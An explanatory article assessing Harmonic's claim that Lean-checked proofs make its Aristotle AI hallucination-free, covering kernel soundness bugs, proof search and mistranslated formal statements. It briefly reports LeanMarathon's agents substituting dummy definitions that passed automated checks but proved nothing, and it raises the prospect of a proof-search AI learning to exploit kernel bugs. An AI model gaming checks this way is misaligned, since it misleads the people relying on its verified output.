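# Vlad Tenev's claim that Lean-verified proofs eliminate AI hallucination

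## What Tenev and Harmonic have claimed

Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the online stock-trading company Robinhood, is also co-founder and executive chairman of the AI company Harmonic. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, answers mathematical questions with proofs that a computer can check. Since 2024, Tenev and Harmonic have said that this check eliminates AI hallucination. They argue that an AI whose reasoning must pass the check cannot present invented reasoning as correct, which makes it more trustworthy and safer than an ordinary chatbot.

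In a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...*, Tenev recalled majoring in mathematics at Stanford, writing an honours thesis under Larry Guth and starting a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Terence Tao taught his first-year course in graduate analysis. Tenev left after that year and claims "dropout status". He and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Achim, its chief executive, had been a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford before co-founding another AI company, Helm.ai.

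The claim is also a sales pitch. Harmonic called itself "a commercial research lab" in its founding post, which Tenev and Achim signed in June 2024. Investors put in $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million in November 2025, and the company's valuation rose from $325 million to $1.45 billion between the first and last of these rounds. Aristotle now has usage-based pricing, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story from October 2026. Sequoia Capital, which led the 2024 round, also produced the podcast on which Tenev talked about his studies. None of this makes the claim false, but it is a reason to note who made each statement and in what kind of document.

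### Hallucination, Lean and formal proof

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as if it were true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write what is likely to come next. The result is often true, but not always, and its tone is the same when it is false. In mathematics, the typical hallucination is a proof that reads well but has one false step in the middle.

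Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs as code that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Tenev says that de Moura wanted a better tool for verifying software, and that mathematicians' enthusiasm for Lean was a surprise.

The New York Times reported a good example of the difference in September 2024, in an article reprinted as The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don't make stuff up?* Achim gave Aristotle a puzzle about a 10-by-10 table filled with a hundred numbers. He asked whether, if you write down the smallest number in each row and the largest in each column, the largest of the small numbers can be greater than the smallest of the large ones. The answer is no. Any row and any column cross at one cell, and the number there is at least the row's smallest and at most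 the column's largest, so no row's smallest number can exceed any column's largest.

A chatbot may well answer "no" too, perhaps with this argument or with a plausible but wrong one. Aristotle wrote its argument in Lean, where the formal statement is the theorem written as code and specifies exactly what must be proved. The formal proof is the code that derives the theorem from its assumptions. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof, and fluent wording doesn't affect the result.

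### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Tenev made his least qualified statement of the claim early, in the June 2024 press release announcing Harmonic's work. He said that mathematics gives a guaranteed basis for accuracy and so "eliminates the hallucinations found in other AI systems". He was speaking of mathematical superintelligence, Harmonic's name for the AI it aims to build, which would reason mathematically better than any human and produce formally verified output. The release's unsigned text also promised that the technology "guarantees accuracy".

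In the release, Harmonic also advertised a score of 83% on MiniF2F, a benchmark that includes Olympiad problems. According to the company's founding post, Aristotle achieved that score in a setting where outside computer algebra systems could settle simple subproblems "in a trusted way", that is, without a Lean proof. When Aristotle had to write the whole proof in Lean, it scored 63%. Harmonic disclosed the outside help in the release, but a result that relies on it has not passed the Lean check on which the company's guarantee depends. Computer algebra systems do not hallucinate in the way chatbots do, but they can have bugs.

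Achim was more careful that September, telling The New York Times that if the system can output an answer, the answer is "basically guaranteed to be correct". The condition matters because Aristotle can fail to find a proof and so give no answer. In the same article, David Silver, a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose AlphaProof system worked similarly, called the approach "a path around hallucinations".

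The best-known version of the slogan comes from a July 2025 release by Harmonic, not from Tenev himself. Aristotle had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, and the company called it "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Tenev is quoted in the release on the future of intelligence and the inventions he hopes for, but he does not mention hallucination there. Harmonic also recommended Aristotle for uses beyond mathematics, calling it the most reliable model for high-stakes, real-world applications.

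Harmonic repeated the claim when it announced its next round of funding in November 2025. *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* says that Aristotle solved five of the six Olympiad problems "while ensuring accuracy and eliminating hallucinations". The wording is defensible for those five proofs, because Lean had accepted them. Aristotle produced no verified solution to the sixth problem, but a missing answer is not a hallucination. In an interview that LexisNexis carried after the Olympiad, Achim said that hallucinations disappear because Harmonic makes the system "output reasoning as code instead of reasoning as English". Harmonic also made the claim in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, an undated post about its gift to the organisation that develops Lean.

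In a long interview of 18 February 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Tenev attached conditions to a claim about peer review. He said that mathematicians used to need colleagues to read a proof and agree that it was complete, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Lean makes this unnecessary provided there is "no bug in the Lean kernel or how you've set up the statement". The same conditions must apply to his claim about hallucination, because it depends on the same check. The kernel is one small program that many experts have examined, whereas a new mistake in setting up the statement can occur with every question.

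Stronger language continued meanwhile. The show notes for a March 2026 episode of Summation with Auren Hoffman, *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence...* (2026), credit Aristotle with eliminating hallucinations and with "100% verified" mathematical outputs, though this is the notes' wording, not Tenev's. In a job advertisement, Harmonic (2026) promised an engine of "absolute precision" and contrasted it with the "maximum-likelihood guesses" of most other AI.

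Harmonic's newest product page, *Aristotle*, is more exact and does not use the word hallucination. In October 2026 the company began to offer Aristotle for checking C software and Verilog chip designs. Harmonic says that AI writes the proofs and Lean checks every step, so a result "never rests on the AI being right". Aristotle reports each property as proved, with the assumptions behind it, as refuted, with a counterexample, or as unresolved. But Harmonic also says that when a customer describes a property in plain English, Aristotle writes the theorem. The result then depends on whether the AI correctly understood what the customer meant.

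At the launch, Achim said that mathematical verification offers "a new way to identify defects and vulnerabilities" (EconoTimes, *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*, 2026). Reuters described Harmonic's technology as aimed at "reducing" hallucinations. Neither statement is enough to show a formal retreat. Engineers who buy verification tools expect a list of assumptions, and the new wording may suit them better than the old.

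### Wrong guesses inside the search

A remark in the February 2026 interview seems to contradict the slogan outright, seven months after Harmonic was advertising a hallucination-free AI model. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether such systems would always need some randomness. Achim replied that hallucinations are "a key part of a reasoning system" because they let a model explore what no human has written down before. He said of large language models (LLMs) that seeking "hallucination-free LLMs doesn't really make much sense". Tenev agreed, and added that some of the most creative people are also "the ones that hallucinate the most".

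The way Aristotle works resolves most of the contradiction. Achim explained in The Cognitive Revolution interview that language models drive the search for a proof, with one part proposing steps and another scoring them. A further component reasons informally and suggests intermediate results toward a distant goal. He said this component makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". These do no harm as long as they stay inside the system, where Lean rejects any step that does not follow and Aristotle tries another. The user receives only what Lean has accepted. Achim therefore wants language models paired with a system that can verify their work from end to end.

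So Achim was using "hallucination" for any wrong guess, including guesses that nobody outside the system sees. The word usually means a falsehood that the system presents as true, and a step that Lean has rejected is never presented as true. The marketing claim is most defensible as a claim about checked output. By Achim's own account, it is wrong as a description of the model, but Harmonic used the word "model" in July 2025.

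The Lean check only filters out bad proofs, so if Aristotle's guesses are poor, the user gets nothing. How often Aristotle is useful therefore depends on the fallible part of the system that generates the guesses, while the check affects only how far to trust the proofs Aristotle returns.

### Why nobody will read a 5,000-page proof

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language. Tenev's main argument for using Lean anyway is that AI proofs may become too long for people to read. In February 2026, he said AI systems might in five years produce proofs of 5,000 pages instead of five or ten, and "Nobody's reading a 5,000-page math proof." He argues that such proofs must still be checked, and that the time this takes should not grow in step with their complexity. He makes the same argument about software, where AI agents can write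 over a million lines of code that no team will read through.

Achim traced the idea to a thought experiment from 2023, which he called the founding one for the company. In it, an AI is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and returns 100,000 pages. Achim said one might as well throw them in the trash, because they probably contain a mistake and nobody could make sense of them anyway.

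Tenev's point about time is not quite right if taken literally, because the kernel has to check every step and so takes longer on a longer proof. But the human work need not grow, since a person only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This matters because expert mathematicians' attention is scarcer than computing time. With that correction, the argument is sound, and it is the most persuasive one Tenev has offered.

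Events have also confirmed it, much sooner than he expected. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Tenev had guessed in 2024 that AI might solve in 2026. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the solution ran to 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, which some 10,000 software agents produced in 88 hours and no human had read in full. At fifty lines per page, the Lean code would fill more than 12,000 pages. In February Tenev had listed OpenAI among the laboratories that had taken the informal approach, but for a result of this size OpenAI supplied Lean code.

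Gamburd objects that OpenAI's proof certifies that the theorem is true without letting another person see why. In his view, a proof has always done both, and mathematicians who accept one that only certifies are giving up the principle that nothing counts as mathematics until a human being has understood it. He is not objecting that the theorem might be false. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the...*, reported that mathematicians were still trying to understand the proof.

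Achim gave two reasons for throwing away the 100,000 pages: they probably contain a mistake, and nobody can follow them. A Lean check deals with the first problem but does much less about the second. Achim disagrees, and calls Lean the most interpretable form that mathematical output can take, because a reader can click from any term to its definition and on down to the foundations. A reader can inspect any single line this way, but the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that this is not enough to understand all 616,000 of them.

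### Three claims in one slogan

"No hallucinations" can mean at least three things, and Tenev, Achim and their company move between them without much notice:

1. A proof that Lean has accepted contains no invalid step.
2. The answer that a user reads is correct.
3. The system is trustworthy and safe.

The claim about invalid steps is the narrowest. It concerns logic and the soundness of Lean's kernel, a small program, and Tenev acknowledges that a kernel bug could let an invalid step through. Harmonic's other claims about guarantees all build on this one.

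Lean's check alone doesn't guarantee that the user's answer is correct. Tenev has compared Aristotle to "an amazing calculator" that one can talk to, as reliable as a calculator and as expressive as ChatGPT or Claude. But a calculator is only reliable for the calculation it is given. Someone who wants 15% of 80 and types 15 × 80 gets 1,200 instead of 12. Calculator users enter the calculation themselves, whereas Aristotle's AI translates a question asked in English into a formal statement. Lean then checks the proof against that statement, even if the translation is wrong. Tenev said in 2024 that turning everyday situations into Lean on the fly was not yet reliable, though by 2026 he knew of no competitor as good at it as Harmonic. Aristotle also adds English comments to its code to explain the proof. Lean ignores these comments, so they can be wrong even when the proof is right.

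The claim about trust and safety is the broadest and the least supported. In their founding post, Tenev and Achim wrote that models with verifiable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe" in ways that current ones are not. Achim said in 2026 that Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by focusing on formally verified output. Yet when Labenz asked about safety in that interview, Tenev said he was not so worried for now because Aristotle's contact with the outside world is tightly constrained, since it outputs Lean files and does not send requests to anyone's email account. His reason depends on Aristotle's limited access rather than its proofs, so it would apply equally to a system that had never proved a theorem.

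## How a Lean check rules out invalid reasoning

Harmonic's guarantee begins with the claim that a proof Lean accepts contains no invalid step. Lean can check each step because it represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type.

In programming, a type determines what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In many languages, a program that divides a word by three won't compile because the types don't fit. In Lean, mathematical statements are types too, and a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a certain property is a pair made up of a number and a proof that it has the property. Lean's kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that with the formal statement. If they match, the program proves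 the theorem; otherwise, the kernel rejects it.

In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Achim compared a theorem to the claim that players can get from one chess position to another. The proof lists the moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rules and confirms that the last one ends in the right position. Checking moves is much easier than playing well, so a small program can check proofs that take an enormous one to find.

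The rule book consists of Lean's rules of inference and, for ordinary mathematics, three axioms. Achim said that each axiom is shorter than a tweet. The first, propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. The axiom of choice lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

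Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's theory is free of contradictions if standard set theory is, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), that result no longer applies directly to Lean 4, the current version, because its developers have since added features to the theory.

### A proof that passes and a proof that fails

Take the theorem that the square of an even number is even. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k. So n × n = 2k × n = 2 × (k × n), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, this becomes:

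```lean
theorem even_square (n k : Nat) (h : n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m :=
  ⟨k * n, by rw [h, Nat.mul_assoc]⟩
```

The first two lines formally state that if n = 2k (an assumption named `h`), then there is a number m such that n × n = 2m. The last line is the proof, written as a pair. The first half gives k × n as the value of m. The second half shows that this value works by replacing n with 2k and then regrouping the multiplication, which `Nat.mul_assoc` permits. Both sides of the equation become 2 × (k × (2 × k)), and Lean accepts the proof. If n = 6 and k = 3, then m is 18, and both n × n and 2m equal 36.

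Now suppose a chatbot writes "n = 2k, so n² = 2k²", failing to square the 2. In Lean, this mistake amounts to giving k × k as the number instead of k × n. After the same two steps, Lean is left with the equation 2 × (k × (2 × k)) = 2 × (k × k). For k = 3, that would mean 36 = 18. A person skimming the argument might well have missed the mistake, but Lean reports an error and rejects the proof because it contains a false step, even though the theorem is true.

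This bad proof never reaches the kernel, because the command `rw` cannot build what the theorem needs. `rw` is a tactic, a helper program that builds part of a proof. Tactics are large and can have bugs, so the kernel checks whatever they build. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes the same division of work, in which tactics build proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them.

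AI systems often run Lean one step at a time through a tool called the Lean REPL. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an older version of the REPL that accepted some incorrect proofs that Lean itself rejects, because it did not send the tactics' work to the kernel. The REPL's developers have since fixed this. Harmonic based Aristotle's own interface on a Lean REPL, but when the search finds a proof, Aristotle also writes it to a separate file and runs Lean on the whole file, checking for kernel errors and listing the axioms used.

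### How Aristotle searches for a proof

Harmonic's technical report of October 2025 describes in more detail the search that Achim outlined, which is a tree search of the kind that game-playing programs use. At each point there is a goal still to prove, and the language model proposes steps in the form of Lean code fragments. Lean runs each fragment, which may fail, prove the goal or replace it with new goals. The search concentrates on branches with promising scores from the model.

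When a fragment splits a goal into several, Aristotle must prove them all. The search starts with the one that looks hardest, because proving the easier ones is of little use if that one can't be proved. Aristotle can also try to prove the opposite of a goal, which lets it discard false goals. Outside the search, this helped it find four exercises that were false as written in the Lean version of a textbook by Terence Tao. One was to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of 3 and the numbers between 1 and 2, although the set has no other member near 3.

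For harder theorems, the informal system writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas (intermediate results) and translates each lemma's statement into Lean. The tree search then tries to prove the lemmas. If the main theorem is still unproved, the informal system keeps the proved lemmas, revises the rest and tries again. Harmonic calls this "a noisy process". Typically the informal proof has gaps and some of the translated lemmas are wrong, even after a round of corrections.

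A draft proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which concerns infinite sequences of whole numbers, contained the kind of error that Tenev's claim is about. One term was smaller than the term before it, and the draft treated this as proof that the sequence would keep falling from then on, which doesn't follow. In an essay-style answer, the error could easily have reached the reader. But Aristotle had to translate the argument into Lean, where that step failed Lean's check, and it repaired the argument in the process.

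A wrongly translated lemma doesn't make the final proof invalid. Aristotle either fails to prove the lemma or proves something true that may not help with the main theorem. But no later step would expose a mistake in the main statement.

A third component, Yuclid, handles plane geometry outside Lean. It applies geometric rules to a diagram and solves equations about angles and lengths until it reaches the conclusion. Harmonic still requires a machine-verified solution, and its published files contain Lean proofs for every Olympiad problem Aristotle solved, including the geometry problem.

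Aristotle, Harmonic's AI, produced Lean-verified proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the AI did the rest. Where a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model suggested candidates and Aristotle had to prove one correct. Between attempts, Harmonic retrained Aristotle on its own failed searches. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold-medal level with formal proofs that year, so the protection against invalid steps comes from Lean and is not unique to Harmonic.

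The report describes an older version of Aristotle. Achim said in February 2026 that the system already looked "quite different" from the Olympiad version, with many parts consolidated and improved. The guarantee comes mainly from the last step, in which Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and that step does not depend on how the search works.

### When Aristotle finds no proof

Since Lean only filters proofs, Aristotle can return none. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Aristotle two recent research papers on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, to translate the proofs in them into Lean.

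Aristotle worked on the first paper for over 40 hours and produced 751 lines, with gaps at the two deepest results marked `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. It worked on the second for over 24 hours and produced 24 lines, in which the only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof. Aristotle failed on both papers, but it marked the gaps, named the missing mathematics in its accompanying reports, and asserted nothing false.

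Zhang and colleagues' system, LeanMarathon, did much better. It divides the work among many AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It proved all seven target theorems from the two papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total and no `sorry`. The researchers estimate that the three runs cost about $1,070 in model usage.

However, this comparison comes from the LeanMarathon paper itself and is not quite even. The developers redesigned LeanMarathon after an earlier version spent about twelve days on the first paper and ended with 26 gaps. Aristotle got no such revision. On a third paper, LeanMarathon lacked the necessary number theory and never reached the target theorem. It substituted dummy definitions, which passed the automated checks but, as Zhang and colleagues write, prove "nothing real".

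Aristotle can also get stuck on contest mathematics. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave it a notoriously hard Olympiad problem from 2009 about a grasshopper that must avoid certain points on a line. After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four helper lemmas but left the main theorem unproved, marked with `sorry`. Lau warns that Lean will compile a file that contains `sorry`, so someone who checks only that the file compiles could mistake an unproved theorem for a proved one. Lean's guarantee applies only to complete proofs, so the user has to know which proofs are complete.

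### Axioms, compiled code and outside tools

A complete proof still depends on its axioms as well as its reasoning. Any Lean file can declare new axioms, including one that assumes the theorem to be proved. A `sorry` works in much the same way, by relying on an axiom called `sorryAx`. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so anyone who checks the list can easily catch this. Harmonic does not count a problem as solved if the proof depends on `sorryAx` or another unsound axiom.

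A subtler risk comes from `native_decide`, a command that lets a proof settle a question by running a compiled program instead of having the kernel do the calculation. This is fast, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler and the code it produces.

Faults at this level do occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with Lean's checkmarks beside them. The trick exploits a fault in a low-level function that cuts up text, and the company stresses that the kernel is not to blame. The release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) list two fixes to that function, one of them for a mismatch between its logical definition and its compiled behavior.

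Whether an outside tool can get a false theorem accepted depends on how a system uses it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on which algebraic laws imply which others, describes programs that call an external prover and build a Lean proof from its output. Lean's kernel then checks that proof, so a bug in the external prover can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

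The other way is to trust the tool's answer, as Harmonic did in 2024 for its score of 83% on MiniF2F, compared with 63% using Lean alone. Harmonic used a validation set of 48 problems, so these scores correspond to 40 and 30 problems. A month later the company announced 90%. Harmonic's *One month in* compares this with the earlier 83% and gives no separate figure for Lean alone.

### Bugs in the kernel

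Tenev's caveat was about the kernel, and events in 2026 have given it more weight. A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can make every statement provable, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4 to make it faster, and *Lean4Lean* says that "Lean's record is no longer spotless."

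In July 2026, the researcher Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted the invalid proof because its kernel failed to check one part of a complicated type definition. An invalid proof made with AI and accepted by the kernel is very close to what Tenev says cannot happen.

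skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces long extracts from an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, and notes that ordinary Lean code could not trigger it. A proof had to send the definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the earlier layer of Lean that would have caught the error.

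Six days before that fix, Lean (2026) had repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a false proof, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel itself. The third was in the memory management beneath it, and an attacker needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory to exploit it.

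That brings the total to five such bugs in under two months, all found with AI. All five required deliberately constructed input, and an AI system trying to write a valid proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is greater with an AI system that learns whatever gets its proofs accepted, because it could learn to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Nothing in these reports suggests that Aristotle has ever done this. Still, the improvements in AI that make long Lean proofs possible are also making bugs in the checker easier to find.

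### Independent checkers

The usual defence against mistakes in Lean's official kernel is to check the proof again with a different program. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, implements Lean's rules separately, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

In the Collatz case, a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the disproof. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but that copy had an unrelated one that Bailey's project had only just fixed, and the false proof happened to exploit both. Lean (2026) therefore advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. De Moura thinks independent checking still works, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it, and that seems right. But two checkers can also share a bug, as nanoda and the kernel did with one of the three September bugs.

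A second checker adds more when it is more independent of the first. Carneiro's lean4lean, for example, follows the official kernel's code closely. Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the kernel's bugs, and it did share the Collatz bug.

Lean Kernel Arena listed five checkers in February, when Bailey and Breitner (2026) discussed it, and 36 by late November, though some are variants of one another. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel now gets all of these right, and nanoda rejects all 97 invalid proofs. Such tests mostly cover mistakes that people have already thought of, so a perfect score does not exclude a new bug. But checking a proof with a second program takes little computing time. Nanoda can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 16 minutes of computing time, roughly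 half what the official kernel needs.

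## Where errors remain: the statement and the translation

Even a kernel without bugs could only confirm that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. Someone who asks Aristotle a question in English needs more than that, because the question goes through four stages before it comes back as an answer. For example:

1. English question: if x and y are whole numbers, zero or larger, can x − y be negative?
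2. Formal statement: for all natural numbers x and y, 0 ≤ x − y.
3. Formal proof: one line of code, which Lean accepts.
4. English answer: no, x − y is never negative.

The answer is wrong, because 3 − 5 = −2. Yet Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem never_negative (x y : Nat) : 0 ≤ x - y :=
  Nat.zero_le (x - y)
```

`Nat`, Lean's type for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), has no negative numbers. Subtraction on it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The formal statement is therefore true and the proof is valid, but the statement doesn't match the intended question. With `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the same statement would be false and could not be proved.

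Lean checks the formal proof against the formal statement, but it does not check either against the original English. The AI translates the question into the formal statement, a step called autoformalisation. If the translation changes the meaning, a person has to notice the error.

A statement can also go wrong through its assumptions:

```lean
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h₁ : n > 5) (h₂ : n < 3) : 1 = 2 := by
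  omega
```

Lean accepts this too (`omega` is a tactic for arithmetic). It has proved only that 1 = 2 if some number is both larger than 5 and smaller than 3. No such number exists, so the theorem never applies. The same assumptions would prove any conclusion. The contradiction is obvious here, but it may not be in a statement that rests on several pages of definitions.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, and 5% of its formal statements are unfaithful. Up to 50 answers could then be wrong even though Lean accepted all 1,000 proofs, though some of the 50 could still be right by luck. The 5% is hypothetical, not a measurement of Aristotle, but a better kernel would not lower the true rate, whatever it is.

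### Erdős Problem #124

The best-known dispute about what Aristotle had proved began in late November 2025. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on problem 124 from a website where another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Within hours, Aristotle had found a proof and written it in Lean.

The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. Each base has a list of powers. For 3, 4 and 7, the lists begin 1, 3, 9, 27, then 1, 4, 16, 64, then 1, 7, 49, 343. Erdős asked whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from the bases' lists of powers, using each entry at most once, whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the bases d add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

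The version that Aristotle proved is easy because each list includes the number 1. Brown's criterion is a known result about lists of numbers in increasing order that start with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. The lists of powers, merged into one, meet this condition. For any entry x, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total over all the bases is at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

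Erdős first posed the problem in a harder form, in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. In that version, the lists leave out the 1s and may start at any later power, so the short argument above no longer works. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would share that factor. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a library of formal statements, now gives the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

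Tenev announced on X that the proof solved a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years, and cited the 1996 paper as the problem's source. Bloom replied that this was "not the problem as posed in that paper". He also warned against the phrase "open for 30 years", because nobody had seriously tried to solve the problem. Hacker News users copied these replies into a discussion of the announcement, along with Alexeev's verdict that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. They also quoted Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them.

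Lean checked the proof correctly, and the formal statement was accurate. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He speculated that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly in those later papers. Tenev's mistake was to describe a valid proof as the answer to a harder question. Aristotle arguably deserves some credit too, because nobody had noticed the missing hypothesis until it found the easy proof.

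Another Erdős problem, 480, is a clearer case of a bad translation. According to the mathematical physicist John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. An AI that searches hard for any proof Lean will accept is fairly good at finding such errors, even when that isn't the goal.

After the news about #124, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, wrote in the same discussion that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right, which Lean cannot check. Bloom answered within a few hours.

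### A correct translation of a wrong proof

Many people instead give the AI a proof written in English and ask for a Lean version. In a Hacker News thread posted by cod1r, a Harmonic employee called a successful translation "a strong vote of confidence that your English proof is solid" and said that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". The employee is right to include that condition, but a successful translation is weaker evidence for the English proof than the first quote suggests.

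Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argued that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem.

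When asked to translate an incorrect written proof into Lean, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean accepted it, and anyone who took that as a check of the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the original was correct.

This happens because the AI keeps revising its Lean code until the code proves the theorem, and nothing in that loop checks whether the code still follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

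Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) summarised the theorem as showing that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, but the two differ in their intermediate steps. One lemma in the paper uses the derivatives of one function to control those of another up to order m. It requires control of the first function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean lemma is weaker because it requires control up to order m + 5 to reach the same conclusion.

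The difference comes from the method. Both arguments add up an infinite series, but the terms shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean version. The Lean version also has a different formula for a bound on the effect of pressure, and derives it in a substantially different way. The comparison required careful checking by hand, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and Bastounis and colleagues expect that there are more mismatches.

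None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false, or even that its paper contains a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the formal theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other because the Lean check does not verify the paper itself.

A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatches, as long as the final formal statement is faithful. But people who want to learn the argument will read the paper, not 616,000 lines of Lean, and Lean hasn't checked the paper. The English comments in Aristotle's code are a smaller example of the same problem, since Lean doesn't check them either. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because someone then has to check the translation.

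### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can get. It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

A textbook might define N as the smallest n for which some equation in n and several other unknowns has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(N + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist and the remark isn't about any actual number.

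The equation x + y = n is an example of this, since x = n and y = 0 always solve it. But the standard function in Lean's library for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts the remark, which reduces to 4 = 4, without warning that the original definition failed.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no AI could always detect such cases. When the equation has at least nine other unknowns, no algorithm can determine in every case whether N exists, even if it could use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the problem even harder, without any upper limit. The researchers conclude that no AI can always either translate a mathematical text faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation.

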